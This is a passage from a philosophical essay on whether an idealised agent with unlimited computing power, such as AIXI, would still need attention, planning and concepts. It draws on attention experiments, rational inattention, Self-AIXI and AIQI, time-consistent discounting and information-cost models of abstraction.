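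Thompson also mentions the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who argued that no computer program can fully capture an organism's organisation, in which every process is the product of another process in the same organism. If Rosen was right, all of AIXI's hypotheses would be false in any world that contains a living thing, because AIXI considers only programs. But an agent can still act well on a false hypothesis if its predictions are close enough, and the bacterium's swimming, at least, follows a rule simple enough to state in two sentences.

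### Whether precariousness is a limit

Di Paolo holds that living things must be precarious, or easy to destroy, and writes that life without precariousness "simply would not be life at all". He therefore rejects calling precariousness a limitation. A limitation is usually something we would be better off without, but on his account nothing would be alive to benefit if precariousness were removed.

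An agent with unlimited computing power would still have to maintain its body, because calculating faster doesn't stop a body from wearing out. A robot arm could still rust, for example. Unlimited computing power would remove only the need to keep the agent's brain supplied. AIXI has nothing to maintain because Hutter defined it as a formula, which has no parts that could break.

Precariousness makes informational limits more severe, because an agent that can die can't safely learn everything by trying. If a wrong code on a four-digit lock kills the agent, it gets only one attempt, and its chance of surviving is one in 10,000, however long it thinks first. If it knows the first two digits from a harmless lock by the same maker, its chance rises to one in 100.

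## Whether the agent would need attention

Psychologists and philosophers give two main explanations for why people attend to some things and not others. One is that the brain can't process everything that reaches the senses. The other is that a body can't do everything at once, so something has to determine what it responds to and how. Unlimited computing power would remove the first limit but not the second.

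### Listening with one ear

In *Some Experiments on the Recognition of Speech*, Cherry (1953) used headphones to play a different message into each of a listener's ears, both recorded by the same speaker. Listeners had to repeat the right-ear message aloud as it played, without mistakes, and they found this easy. The left-ear message began and ended in ordinary English, but the middle was a man speaking English for some listeners and a woman speaking English, speech played backwards or a steady tone for others. Each person took part in only one test, so nobody knew what Cherry would ask about.

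Listeners always noticed the tone, and nearly always noticed when a woman's voice replaced a man's. They recognized ordinary speech as speech but couldn't report any of its words, and some took the backwards speech for normal. When Cherry switched the left-ear message to German in another test, listeners said afterwards that they didn't know what language it was but had assumed it was English.

Broadbent (1958), in *Perception and Communication*, drew on results like these to propose that the nervous system works to some extent as a single channel of limited capacity. A filter in front of the channel lets through sounds that share a physical feature, such as pitch, loudness or direction. A temporary store can hold other sounds, but only for a few seconds.

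Broadbent measured capacity by the amount of information, not the number of sounds. He describes an experiment by Webster and Thompson in which each message had a call sign, carrying about 15 bits, and three unpredictable words, carrying about 40. When messages overlapped, listeners repeated no more words in a given time than when messages came separately, but they identified more call signs. People can therefore take in two things at once if neither contains much information.

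One of Broadbent's experiments shows that listeners lose what they don't select. They looked at a sheet of numbered sections with a symbol in each, while two voices asked different questions at the same time, such as "Is there a cross in section two?" A visual signal showed which voice to answer. The signal helped if it came before the questions, but if it came afterwards, listeners did not do significantly better than with no signal.

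This experiment would also show whether an unlimited agent had a filter. AIXI keeps its complete history, so once it had learned what the voices and the signal meant, it would answer equally well whether the signal came before or after the questions. A filter that discarded one of the questions could only make it worse at this task.

The human filter is not as strict as Broadbent's model suggests. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Attention*, people repeating one of two messages can still notice their own name in the other. Cherry also played the same passage into both ears with a delay between them, which he gradually reduced. Nearly all his listeners eventually realised that both ears were getting the same words, so they must have recognised some of the words they were supposed to be ignoring. Broadbent later agreed, in *This Week's Citation Classic* (1984), that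 the framework of his book needed replacing. But on any theory that explains attention only by limited processing capacity, an agent with unlimited capacity would not need it.

### What it costs to notice something

Economists have a precise version of this explanation in the theory of rational inattention, which Christopher Sims introduced. Suppose an agent wants to know some quantity, such as the temperature of a room. Its uncertainty is the variance $v$, which is the average squared error of its best guess. Taking in $k$ units of information reduces this error to $v e^{-2k}$, and each unit costs $c$. The agent therefore chooses $k$ to minimise

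$$v e^{-2k} + c k.$$

Each additional unit removes less error than the one before but costs the same, so at some point it stops being worthwhile. Setting the derivative, $-2v e^{-2k} + c$, to zero gives

$$k = \tfrac{1}{2} \ln \frac{2v}{c}$$

when this is positive. Otherwise the best $k$ is 0, and the agent ignores the quantity altogether. The formula uses natural units of information, and one bit is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, of these.

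Suppose $c = 2$ and there are two quantities, with variances 4 and 1. For the first, $k = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 4 = \ln 2$, so the agent takes in one bit. This reduces the error from 4 to 1 and adds 1.39 for the information, for a total of 2.39. For the second, $k = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 1 = 0$, because one bit would reduce the error by only 0.75, from 1 to 0.25, and would also add 1.39. The agent therefore attends to the first quantity and ignores the second. It would do the same if $c$ were zero but its channel could carry only one bit in total, as in Broadbent's model.

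If $c$ falls to 0.5, the agent takes in two bits about the first quantity and one about the second. As $c$ approaches zero, the information it takes in about each grows without limit, and it ignores nothing.

Unlimited computing power makes $c$ zero only if $c$ measures the computation needed to process signals that have already reached the agent's senses. If the agent has to walk to another room to read the thermometer, $c$ is still above zero.

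Liu's work on the difficulty of interpreting evidence gives a limited agent another reason to ignore information it has already received. Suppose approving a safe drug is worth 10 and rejecting it 5, while approving a dangerous drug is worth 1 and rejecting it 10. A regulator who rejects every drug without reading the test results always gets at least half of the best possible expected value. Assuming $P \neq NP$, another standard conjecture in computer science, Liu proves that no efficient method can guarantee more than half after every result of every testing process, unless it makes some of its choices at random. Ignoring the results therefore gives a regulator as good a guarantee as any fast method that makes no random choices, whereas a regulator with unlimited computing power should always read them.

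One might still worry that an agent that processes everything would be distracted. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* describes a model by the psychologist Nilli Lavie in which people are more distractible when a task is easy, because they have spare capacity. This would explain why people overhear the next table while reading casually in a coffee shop but don't notice coughing during a difficult exam. In the Stroop task, people often take twice as long to name the colour of the ink a word is printed in when the word names a different colour.

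But the ink colour and the word each prompt an answer, and people can say only one at a time. The difficulty may therefore come from a conflict between responses, not from a limit on how much the brain can process. AIXI would also register the word, but it would name the ink colour if that earned the reward.

### Two balls and two legs

In 1987 the psychologists Alan Allport and Odmar Neumann separately argued that attention comes from this need to connect a particular input with a particular response. The philosopher Wayne Wu, in *Attention as Selection for Action* (2011), develops their idea with an example. Someone sees a football and a basketball and can kick either ball with either leg. That makes four possible kicks, but they can perform only one at a time. Unless something links one ball to one leg, they won't kick at all. Wu calls this the Many-Many Problem, because there are many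 possible inputs and many possible responses.

The problem would remain even if the person could process all the information for all four kicks, because it comes from having only one body. In real life there is far more to select. The kicker has to be guided by the ball's location rather than its colour. Thinking poses the same problem, since someone trying to recall the capital of Germany has to draw on what they know about Germany rather than France.

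Wu doesn't count every kind of selection as attention. A machine that sorts gum balls by size selects, and so does a neuron that responds only to a certain stimulus, but neither attends to anything. For Wu, attending to something means selecting it to guide what one does, and in deliberate action the subject's intention determines what they select. When someone kicks a football, for example, attending to the ball is selecting it to guide the kick.

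Involuntary attention is an obvious difficulty for the view that attention is selection for action, because a loud bang grabs our attention whether or not we intend to do anything about it. In *What is Attention?*, Wu replies that "action" includes simple responses such as turning towards the sound, and mental ones such as wondering what it was. *A dilemma for 'selection-for-action'* objects that Wu must either deny clear cases of captured attention or count many inattentive episodes as attentive.

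In *Attention as Selection for Action Defended*, Wu later defended the weaker claim that selecting something to guide a response is enough for attending to it. This leaves open whether there are other ways to attend. But if acting requires selecting an input to guide the response, the weaker claim still implies that any agent that acts has to attend, including one with unlimited computing power.

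The philosopher Denis Buehler disputes even the weaker claim. People watching a rapid series of images often miss a second target that comes soon after the first. But Joo and colleagues found that people didn't show this lapse when they had to say which of two groups of circles had the larger average size. Buehler concludes that people can select information for a task without attending to it. Wu replies that people lacked only focused attention, and were still attending to the circles as a group in a more distributed way. Joo and colleagues draw the same distinction, so their experiment doesn't refute Wu.

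### Whether AIXI selects an input

AIXI seems to meet Wu's conditions for attention easily. In *Movements of Mind. Post 2*, he writes that once an agent has inputs, outputs and the biases needed to settle which inputs go with which outputs, attention "comes for free". AIXI has the percepts in its history as inputs and a set of possible actions as outputs, and we could regard its pursuit of reward as the bias.

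However, when AIXI takes the maximum over its actions, it selects a response, not an input. Faced with the two balls, it would use its entire history to evaluate every possible kick, then choose the kick with the highest expected reward. It would never pick out the football to guide its kick. Its history works as a single input with many possible responses, so its problem is one-to-many.

Wu imagines a creature aware of several objects, all equally salient to it. When a new object appears, the creature is aware of one more. He says that the creature lacks attention, and that making new objects look brighter would not give it attention. AIXI treats its inputs in much the same way. People can attend to a whole group of circles at once, but they still select the average size to answer a question about it. AIXI doesn't single out any feature of its history, so it doesn't attend to everything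 at once in the way they do.

A defender of Wu's account could reply that AIXI's choices still depend on some inputs and not on others. In the left/right example, once AIXI has tried going right, its best choice depends on a single past payoff. Suppose AIXI also sees the sky in each cycle, and the sky has the same 30% chance of being grey whichever world AIXI is in. Changing the payoff from 0 to 1 would change what AIXI does next, but changing the sky from blue to grey would not.

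The result requires this dependence. With a lifetime of ten cycles, an agent that tried going right once and then went left whatever happened would expect a total reward of 4.7, compared with AIXI's 5.6. But dependence is too weak to count as attention, because the gum-ball machine's behaviour also depends on the size of each ball and not on its colour, and a door lock's behaviour depends on the shape of the key.

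Wu would exclude the machine because it has no intentions. AIXI is arguably different in that it pursues a goal, but Wu identifies attention with a process of selecting, and AIXI processes the payoff and the sky in the same way, by comparing both with what each program predicts. Seeing a grey sky multiplies the weights of the two worlds, 0.8 and 0.2, by 0.3, giving 0.24 and 0.06, which is still four to one. The sky makes no difference because it changes both weights by the same factor, not because AIXI has set it aside.

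If attention required only that actions depend on evidence, every successful agent in the left/right world would have it, including a lookup table. The claim that an unlimited agent needs attention would then mean only that its actions must respond to relevant evidence. But if attention requires a process that selects an input, as Wu's account suggests, AIXI shows that an agent can do as well as possible without it. This conclusion doesn't depend on whether AIXI has intentions.

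Two other objections to Wu raise the question of whether AIXI faces a selection problem at all. *Problems for Selection Problems* (2024) describes his selection problem as a choice among several causally possible alternatives, and objects that prior causes make some intentional actions inevitable. AIXI is an extreme case, because its history and formula determine its action unless two actions tie. We could say that AIXI had alternatives in the sense that it would have taken another action if its history had been different, but the gum-ball machine has alternatives in that sense too.

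In *Attention as Selection for Action: A Challenge*, Aaron Henry asks whether attending is itself an action. If it is, it seems to require an earlier act of attending, and so on without end. If it is only a reflex, the agent seems to play no part in its own action. AIXI avoids the regress because it never has to choose to apply its formula. But its history then determines its response, except when actions tie, so AIXI looks more like an elaborate reflex than a subject directing its attention. Henry thinks Wu's account can be developed to avoid the dilemma, but applying it to AIXI would still require identifying something AIXI does to select its inputs.

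### Where to point the eyes

Cherry's listeners received both messages whichever one they followed. Vision is different. Only the fovea, a small part of the retina, provides fine detail, so we have to keep moving our eyes to point it at whatever interests us. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that every agent with a body has similar limits, because it is in a particular place and its senses have limited resolution.

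Suppose a robot running AIXI has to keep track of two dials on opposite walls and can read only one in each cycle. The dials drift at random, which adds 4 to the variance of the robot's guess about dial A in each cycle and 1 to the variance of its guess about dial B. Reading a dial reduces the variance of the robot's guess about it to zero until the next cycle. The smaller the robot's total squared error, the more reward it gets.

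If the robot always watches dial A, its error about B grows without limit. If it alternates, its error is 1 in one cycle and 4 in the next, an average of 2.5. It does best by reading A twice for every reading of B, which leaves errors of 1, 2 and 4, an average of about 2.33. Reading A three times for every reading of B raises the average to 2.5 again. Once AIXI had learned how the dials behave, it would find the best schedule immediately, but no amount of computing power would let it do better with one camera.

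An observer would naturally say that the robot pays more attention to A. For AIXI, turning the camera is just another action, chosen in the same way as going right to learn which world it is in. But here, taking the maximum over actions does select an input, because the camera's direction determines what the next observation will be about.

Overt attention means moving the eyes or another sense organ towards something. Wu's example is a wolf that follows its prey with its eyes. Covert attention needs no movement, as when someone at a concert concentrates on one instrument in the orchestra. An unlimited agent does not need covert attention to save effort, since it can process all the instruments at once. But if its sensory channel is narrow, it still has to direct its senses. Even then, it could follow the best schedule for the two dials from a lookup table, without comparing the places it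 might look. If the robot had a second camera, it could watch both dials constantly and would not need a schedule.

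## Whether the agent would need planning

A robot that reads its dials on a stored schedule deals sensibly with the future without thinking about it. Whether it plans depends on what planning means. Planning can mean looking ahead, which is working out where the available actions would lead before choosing one. It can also mean committing oneself, as when someone decides on Monday what to do on Friday and treats the decision as settled. A chess player looks ahead at every move but can rethink everything after each reply. Someone who has promised to be home by seven is committed, even if they never considered where that would lead.

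### Searching and looking up

AIXI looks ahead to the end of its life. In the left/right example with ten cycles, it has 1,024 possible sequences of moves, and its formula includes the outcome of each one in both worlds. With a thousand cycles, the number of sequences has 302 digits. But for any lifetime of more than four cycles, the lookup table described earlier needs only three lines: one for the first trip to the right, one for a reward of 1 and one for a reward of 0.

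An agent that follows these lines doesn't need to look ahead while it acts. Whoever wrote the lines may have looked ahead, just as Block's programmers did the thinking for his machine, but the lines could also arise without anyone looking ahead. A breeder could start with thousands of random rules, try each in many ten-cycle lives, and copy the ones that earned the most on average. The three lines would then spread.

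The breeder uses a great many lives, but the unlimited agent has only one. A harder test is whether an agent that starts out ignorant can learn within a single life to match AIXI without searching. Researchers have defined two agents meant to do this.

### Predicting oneself instead of searching

Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, describe an agent called Self-AIXI that treats its own behaviour as one more thing to predict. Like AIXI, it weighs hypotheses about its environment. It also weighs hypotheses about its own policy, and adjusts their weights according to how well they predicted what it did. The two agents choose their actions as follows:

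$$\text{AIXI: } \arg\max_a Q^*_\xi(h,a) \qquad\qquad \text{Self-AIXI: } \arg\max_a Q^\zeta_\xi(h,a)$$

$Q$ is the future reward that the agent expects if it takes action $a$ after history $h$, and $\xi$ (xi) is its weighted mixture of possible environments. The star means that AIXI assumes it will make the best possible choice in every later cycle. The $\zeta$ (zeta) is Self-AIXI's weighted mixture of policies, and means that Self-AIXI assumes it will act as this mixture predicts. Self-AIXI therefore maximizes only over its present action. Whenever it chooses a better action than it had predicted, that choice goes into its history, so in the next cycle it predicts that it will act slightly better.

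In the left/right example with ten cycles, suppose Self-AIXI expects to keep going left if it goes left now. If it goes right now, it expects to use what it learns with probability $s$ and to go back to the left regardless with probability $1-s$. Going right is then worth $5.6s + 4.7(1-s)$, which is more than the 5.0 from staying left only if $s$ is greater than one third. If $s$ is lower, the agent stays left and never sees what it would have done after trying right, so it gets no evidence to correct its estimate of $s$.

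A proof that Self-AIXI learns to do as well as AIXI has to exclude traps of this kind. Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected reward, judged by its own beliefs, approaches AIXI's. They assume that Self-AIXI's shortfall after actions it doesn't take is not, on average, much larger than its shortfall after those it does take, and they conjecture that this holds except in exotic cases. Kim and Lee, in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, agree with an earlier critic that the assumption is unjustified. They show that it is unnecessary if Self-AIXI acts at random in a small fixed share of cycles, although its performance then only comes close to the best possible. Acting at random eventually leads the agent to go right and learn what it does afterwards.

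Catt and colleagues use "planning" and "search" interchangeably, and in that sense Self-AIXI doesn't plan, but it does look ahead. To value going right, it has to predict what it would do next and how the world would respond, cycle after cycle. It considers the future it expects instead of comparing all the futures it could choose, like someone who turns down a gym membership because they know they would stop going.

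Catt and colleagues also compared simplified, computable versions of both agents. The simplified Self-AIXI did better on three test problems and equally well on two. They criticize AIXI for wasting computation by searching again after every observation. This is a good reason to build something like Self-AIXI on a real computer, but an agent with unlimited computing power doesn't need to save computation.

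### Predicting only the return

Kim and Lee's own agent, AIQI, has no model of its environment either. It predicts only its return, the reward it will collect over the next $H$ cycles, with later rewards counting for less.

In each cycle, AIQI labels some of its past actions with the return that followed. It can't label its latest actions, because part of their return is still to come, so it uses actions spaced at least $H$ cycles apart. If $H$ and the spacing are both ten, then in cycle 31 it uses the returns that followed its actions in cycles 1, 11 and 21, and in cycle 32 those from cycles 2, 12 and 22. It then weighs hypotheses about how the return depends on the action and on what went before, much as AIXI weighs hypotheses about percepts, and uses them to predict a return for each action it could take now. Usually it takes the action with the highest predicted return, but with a small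 fixed probability it picks an action at random.

Suppose AIQI lives in an endless version of the left/right example, at first favours going left, and acts at random in 2% of cycles. It goes right by chance in about 1% of cycles. In the 5-bit world, the returns after going right are higher, so it comes to prefer right without considering what it might learn from a trial. In the 3-bit world, it continues to go right in 1% of cycles and loses half a point each time. AIXI would have needed one trial in either world. In a life of ten cycles, this AIQI has about a 90% chance of never going right.

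Kim and Lee therefore prove that, in the long run and with suitable settings, AIQI comes as close as one likes to the best possible performance and stays there. For example, suppose each reward counts 99% as much as the one before and the best conceivable return is 1. AIQI's shortfall will eventually stay at or below 0.1 if it predicts returns over 917 cycles, spaces them 1,307 cycles apart, rounds them to 10,000 levels and acts at random once in 10,000 cycles. Kim and Lee cite a proof that no policy without randomness, including AIXI, can have this kind of guarantee for shortfalls below 0.25.

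The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because it compares AIQI with the best any policy could do from the position AIQI has reached. If one of its two actions is always to jump off a cliff, an AIQI that acts at random once in 10,000 cycles has less than a 1% chance of surviving 100,000 cycles. After it dies, no policy could earn any reward, so its shortfall is zero. Catt and colleagues chose a different standard for Self-AIXI partly because earlier work had shown that agents that always learn to be optimal are certain to die.

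The proof also requires a grain of truth, which means the true hypothesis must be among those AIQI considers. AIQI's return depends on what it will do later, so the true hypothesis about its returns has to describe AIQI as well as the world. Kim and Lee meet this condition with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that can answer questions about machines that themselves consult it.

### Learning from a clumsy predecessor

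Unlike AIXI, AIQI lacks a property that Kim and Lee call self-optimizing. A self-optimizing agent can learn to act as well as possible from a long record of how someone else behaved in its world, provided that some single policy can do so in every world under consideration.

A simplified version of their counterexample is a safe that opens if the agent presses the same button three times in a row. Opening it brings a reward of 1, starting and failing to finish brings 0, and not starting brings 0.2. The agent's predecessor often started, but pressed a wrong button in nine out of ten attempts. Starting therefore brought an average reward of 0.1 in the record, so AIQI concludes that not starting is better. AIXI can learn from the same record how the safe works, and then predict what would happen if it pressed the right button three times.

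If AIQI had produced the record itself, it would eventually have learned to open the safe. It would sometimes reach the last press by chance and learn which button to choose there. This would make the second press worth getting right, and eventually the first. AIQI would reach the same policy as AIXI, but only after many failures that AIXI could have avoided by planning.

The experiments with AIQI also show an agent using more experience in place of planning. Kim and Lee compared computable versions of AIQI and AIXI on three small problems, running each agent eight times on each. The problems were rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that repeats rock after winning with it and otherwise plays at random, a poker game with three cards, and finding a goal on a grid of 16 squares. The version of AIXI simulated 200 futures for each decision, or 40 on the grid, while AIQI simulated none. For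 the same computing time, AIQI did better on all three problems. But it ran for 100,000 cycles and the version of AIXI for only 10,000, and Kim and Lee note that this version can reach optimal performance with far more computation.

An agent with unlimited computing power but limited experience should search through possible futures, because the search lets it get more out of each observation and can't exhaust its computing power. So unless the agent already has a suitable lookup table, it has a better reason to look ahead than we do.

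### Whether AIQI has a world model

Richens and colleagues conclude from their theorem about world models that there is "no model-free path" to general agents. Kim and Lee conclude that an agent can become nearly optimal without an explicit world model. Both claims can be true, partly because Richens and colleagues study agents that can pursue many goals on request, while Kim and Lee's agent, AIQI, has only one fixed aim.

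For example, suppose AIQI gets a reward whenever a door opens and has learned to push rather than pull. That choice doesn't reveal how likely the door is to open. If the reward changes so that AIQI gets it when the door stays shut, the old returns no longer help it choose, and it has to collect new ones. An agent that had learned how often the door opens could use that knowledge as soon as it noticed the change.

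Suppose instead that AIQI earns a reward of 1 for each correct bet in the ten-push test described earlier, and learns to bet well. An observer could then work out the door's odds from its choices. AIQI might predict a return of 0.65 from betting on at most three openings, but it never has to predict whether the next push will open the door. It is therefore model-free in how it calculates, even though its policy contains the information about the door that the theorem concerns.

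### How people ration looking ahead

People have to decide how much to look ahead because it takes time and effort. Suppose someone has to take one of two closed boxes, each of which contains −10, −5, 5 or 10 points with equal probability. If they take a box without looking, they expect 0 points. If they open one, they can keep it when the number is positive and take the other when it is negative, which raises their expected score to 3.75. Opening the second box can't improve their choice if the first contained 10 or −10, but if the first contained 5 or −5, it adds another 1.25 points on average. So if they lose one point for each look, they should sometimes look twice, and if they lose two, they should never look twice. If they lose nothing for looking, they can always open both without lowering their expected score.

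Psychologists have turned a larger version of this problem into a computer game. Players choose a route of three moves for a spider on a web, where each position is worth −10, −5, 5 or 10 points. Before moving, they can click on positions to reveal their values, working outwards from the start, but each click takes three seconds. In the first experiment, 95 players earned 0.92 points less per round than they could have with the same number of clicks, and 4.94 more than they would have by clicking at random. They made 81.5% of their clicks on a path that looked at least as good as any other at that point, compared with 51.7% for random clicking.

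Players also adapted to where the large gains and losses were. They tended to check the starts of several paths when the stakes were highest there, and to follow one path to its end before looking at another when the stakes were highest at the end. In a version where players could click anywhere, they often began at the end of a path if the stakes were highest there. However, they were biased towards continuing from positions they had already revealed. When the stakes were the same everywhere, they did this with 92.4% of their clicks, compared with 75.5% under the best strategy.

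The clicks stand for thoughts, which an agent with unlimited computing power wouldn't need to ration. But it would still have to click in the actual game, because it can't calculate the points hidden behind a cover. To make thinking visible, the experimenters replaced a limit on computation with a limit on information. The game therefore shows that people allocate a scarce resource well, but it doesn't show that AIXI could ignore the same scarcity.

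Other research concerns mental planning. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* models people as choosing subgoals that reduce the computation needed to plan individual actions, and the model predicted people's subgoals well in a large experiment. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* suggests that skilled people cope with long searches by judging when more thought is worthwhile.

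### Treating a question as settled

People can also save thought by not reopening questions they have already decided. The philosopher Bratman (1987) develops this idea in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, treating intentions as parts of larger plans that are usually incomplete. Suppose someone decides on Monday to visit her sister on Friday. She hasn't chosen a train, but she has to choose one in time, and she can't accept a dinner invitation for Friday. She also needs a special reason to change her mind. According to *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*' review of *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, a collection of his later essays, Bratman thinks anyone who ignores such demands is reasoning incompetently.

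Bratman argues that we need plans because we can't deliberate afresh at every moment, and because we have to coordinate with other people and with our own later actions. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) allow that some agent might compute the best available course of action at each instant. But real agents need time for this, and the longer they deliberate, the more likely the world is to change in ways that undermine their starting assumptions.

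AIXI is an agent of the kind that Bratman, Israel and Pollack set aside, because its world doesn't change while it thinks. Before each action, it works out a complete plan, with an action for every percept that might arrive in each later cycle. It carries out the first action, discards the rest and starts again. Committing to the plan would not change what AIXI does, because it reaches the same conclusion when the next percept arrives. In the left/right example, it plans to go left if the trial brings 0, and when the trial does bring 0, going left is still best.

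However, the new calculation may disagree with the old one. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) calls this time inconsistency and attributes it to bad planning, because the agent wrongly predicts its own actions. AIXI avoids it by counting all rewards equally up to a fixed last cycle. But an agent that weights future rewards differently can disagree with its later self even if it never miscalculates.

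### Changing one's mind without learning anything

Suppose an unlimited agent multiplies a reward that is $t$ cycles away by $1/(1+t)$. It can have either 10 points in seven cycles or 6 points in five. The 10 points are now worth $10/8 = 1.25$ and the 6 points $6/6 = 1$, so it prefers to wait for the 10. Four cycles later, the 10 points are three cycles away and the 6 points are one cycle away. The 10 points are then worth $10/4 = 2.5$ and the 6 points $6/2 = 3$, so the agent takes the 6. Its preference changed even though it learned nothing new and made no error in either calculation.

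Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, mention that many people prefer \$110 in 31 days to \$100 in 30 days, but \$100 today to \$110 tomorrow. They prove that an agent avoids such reversals in every environment if and only if the weights it gives to future cycles keep the same proportions over time. In a separate example, an agent prefers the later of two rewards only if it gives that reward more than 0.6 times the weight of the earlier one. The ratio is 0.75 at first, but falls to 0.6 after three cycles and 0.5 after four, so the agent comes to prefer the earlier reward.

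If the agent's weights depend only on how far away a reward is, they must fall by the same percentage in each cycle to avoid reversals. An agent whose weights fall by 10% per cycle always gives the later reward $0.9^2 = 0.81$ times the weight of the earlier one, so it keeps preferring the 10 points. An agent with a fixed lifetime also avoids reversals, because every reward up to its last cycle always has a weight of 1. But an agent that always cares only about the next few cycles can do very badly.

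In Lattimore and Hutter's example, an agent can collect a single reward whenever it likes. The reward is 1/2 in the first cycle, 2/3 in the second, 3/4 in the third, and so on. If the agent cares only about the present cycle and the next one, it decides in the first cycle to wait for 2/3, and in the second to wait for 3/4. It keeps waiting forever and gets nothing, although it always intends to collect the reward in the next cycle. More computing power wouldn't help, because in each cycle the agent correctly finds that waiting one more cycle would be better.

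### Binding a later self

A commitment would make a difference here. If the agent choosing between 10 and 6 points foresees that its preference will reverse, it knows that without a commitment it will take the 6, which it now values at 1. Since it now values the 10 at 1.25, it should be willing to give up as much as 0.25 of immediate reward for a lock that stops it from taking the 6 later.

A lookup table would work as such a lock. If the agent writes down its whole policy at the start and then follows it without recalculating, it waits for the 10. An agent whose valuations are consistent over time acts the same way whether it recalculates in each cycle or follows a table, but here the table produces a different result.

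Whether that result is better depends on which valuation we use. At the start, waiting for the 10 is better by 0.25, but four cycles later it is worse by 0.5. Unlimited computing power can't settle which valuation should count. Anyone who thinks the agent ought to keep to its plan has to explain why a valuation it no longer holds should govern what it does now.

If the agent can't commit itself to a plan, Lattimore and Hutter suggest that it treat its later selves as other players in a game. In one of their examples, an agent can take a reward that it values at 8, or continue towards one that it values at 9. It foresees that its next self would instead choose an outcome it now values at 5, so it takes the 8. The agent predicts its own actions correctly, so its disagreement with its later self isn't a planning error.

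Treating the agent's later selves as players in a game doesn't always settle what to do. In the example of the growing reward, none of the selves has any reason to abandon a policy of collecting in odd-numbered cycles if the reward is still there, but the same is true of a policy of collecting in even-numbered cycles. The agent should wait if it expects its next self to collect, and collect now if it expects its next self to wait. Bratman's idea that plans coordinate a person's actions over time fits this case well, because a settled plan would give each self an expectation about what the next will do.

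An unlimited agent can also benefit from commitment when it deals with others, even if its own valuations never change. Suppose a neighbour offers to help it move house today in return for help next week, after which they will never meet again. Each gains 3 points from being helped and loses 1 by helping, so both would gain 2 overall. But if the agent recalculates next week, after it has been helped, it will find no reward in returning the favour. A neighbour who foresees this will refuse to help, and neither will gain anything. The agent could get the help by leaving a deposit of 2 points that it forfeits if it doesn't turn up. A person known for treating promises as settled wouldn't need to leave a deposit. Nor would an agent that followed a lookup table listing "help" as its action for next week, if the neighbour could read the table.

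## Whether the agent would need concepts

People constantly think in general terms such as "help", which covers carrying a sofa, holding a door and lending a van. They need very few of these terms to cover an enormous number of things. Long before Hutter defined AIXI, philosophers were asking whether a greater mind would have to think this way.

### Minds that see everything at once

Thomas Aquinas considered a closely related question in the thirteenth century, in the *Summa Theologiae* article *Whether the knowledge of God is discursive*. Discursive thought moves from one thing to another, as ours does when we turn from one thought to the next or reason from principles to conclusions. Aquinas argues that God does neither. Even we can take in many things at once if we see them in a single thing, such as a mirror, and God sees everything at once in himself, because he is the cause of everything.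 God also does not reason to conclusions, because that means moving from something known to something unknown, and nothing is unknown to him.

In *Critique of Judgment* (1790), Immanuel Kant contrasts our understanding with an intuitive understanding that would have no concepts. Ours starts from general concepts and relies on the senses to supply particular cases. For example, the concept of a dog doesn't determine whether the next dog will have spots. An intuitive understanding would grasp a whole and proceed from it to the parts. It would also have no idea of things that are possible but not actual, because all its objects would be actual. Kant doesn't try to prove that such a mind is possible, only that the idea of it contains no contradiction.

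Aquinas's argument rests on God being the cause of everything he knows. Kant's rests on the fact that we have to receive objects through our senses, while an intuitive understanding would not. Both therefore imagine a mind free of informational as well as computational limits. Unlimited computing power might let an agent see a theorem as soon as it saw the axioms, but AIXI in the left/right example can't know what going right will bring until it has tried it.

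AIXI also considers countless possible worlds, at most one of which is actual, so it depends on the distinction between the possible and the actual, which Kant's intuitive mind would lack. Kant thought that no finite reason of our kind, however much greater than ours, could explain a blade of grass by mechanical laws alone. AIXI is arguably of our kind in this respect, since it has to wait for its percepts. But this doesn't show that it sorts things into kinds. Kant held that we use concepts to think about merely possible things, whereas each of AIXI's programs can specify a possible world down to the last percept without referring to kinds.

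### Two drugs for four illnesses

The modern argument that concepts compensate for our limits starts from the cost of telling things apart. Genewein, Leibfried and colleagues (2015), in *Bounded Rationality, Abstraction, and Hierarchical Decision-Making*, describe an agent that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[U(W,A)] - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\, I(W;A).$$

$W$ is the situation, $A$ is the action and $U$ measures how well the action suits the situation. The mutual information $I(W;A)$ is the number of bits that the agent's action reveals about its situation. It is 0 if the agent always does the same thing, and 2 if the agent faces four equally likely situations and has a different action for each. Each bit carries a penalty of $1/\beta$, so a larger $\beta$ means a smaller penalty.

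Suppose a vet sees four equally likely illnesses, two of the lungs and two of the skin. The right drug earns 1 point, the drug for the other illness of the same organ earns 0.8, and any other drug earns 0. Without any information, the vet can only give every animal the same drug, which earns $(1 + 0.8)/4 = 0.45$ on average. With a test that shows which organ is affected, the vet can give one drug for both lung illnesses and another for both skin illnesses, which earns 0.9 on average. With a test that identifies the illness, the vet earns 1. The table shows the average score after subtracting the points charged for the test.

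| What the vet can tell apart | Bits | Free | 0.05 per bit | 0.2 per bit | 0.5 per bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Lungs from skin | 1 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| All four illnesses | 2 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

If each bit of information reduces the vet's payoff by between 0.1 and 0.45, the vet does best by treating the two lung illnesses as one kind and the two skin illnesses as another. If the reduction is below 0.1, the vet does best by telling all four apart. The best grouping also depends on the payoffs. A test that put one lung illness and one skin illness in each group would give as much information but yield only 0.5 before the deduction.

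Genewein and colleagues illustrate this with a shop that recommends products. For a customer who buys limes, the best recommendation is cane sugar, which scores 3. The best-selling fruit scores 2.2, and the best-selling item in food and cooking scores 1.6. As the penalty for using information rises, the system moves from specific recommendations to categories, then to broader ones. However, the system only learns when to use these categories, because its designers had already included an action that suits each one moderately well.

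In another example from Genewein and colleagues, an animal meets insects, rodents and big cats, each in three sizes. It can hunt the insects and rodents but has to flee from the cats. When using information carries only a small penalty, the animal does best to distinguish the sizes of insects, because different sizes call for different hunting methods, but not the sizes of cats, because it should flee from all of them. When they make the penalty for adapting the action to what the animal perceives ten times as large, it does best not to distinguish insects from rodents either, and perceives only predators and prey.

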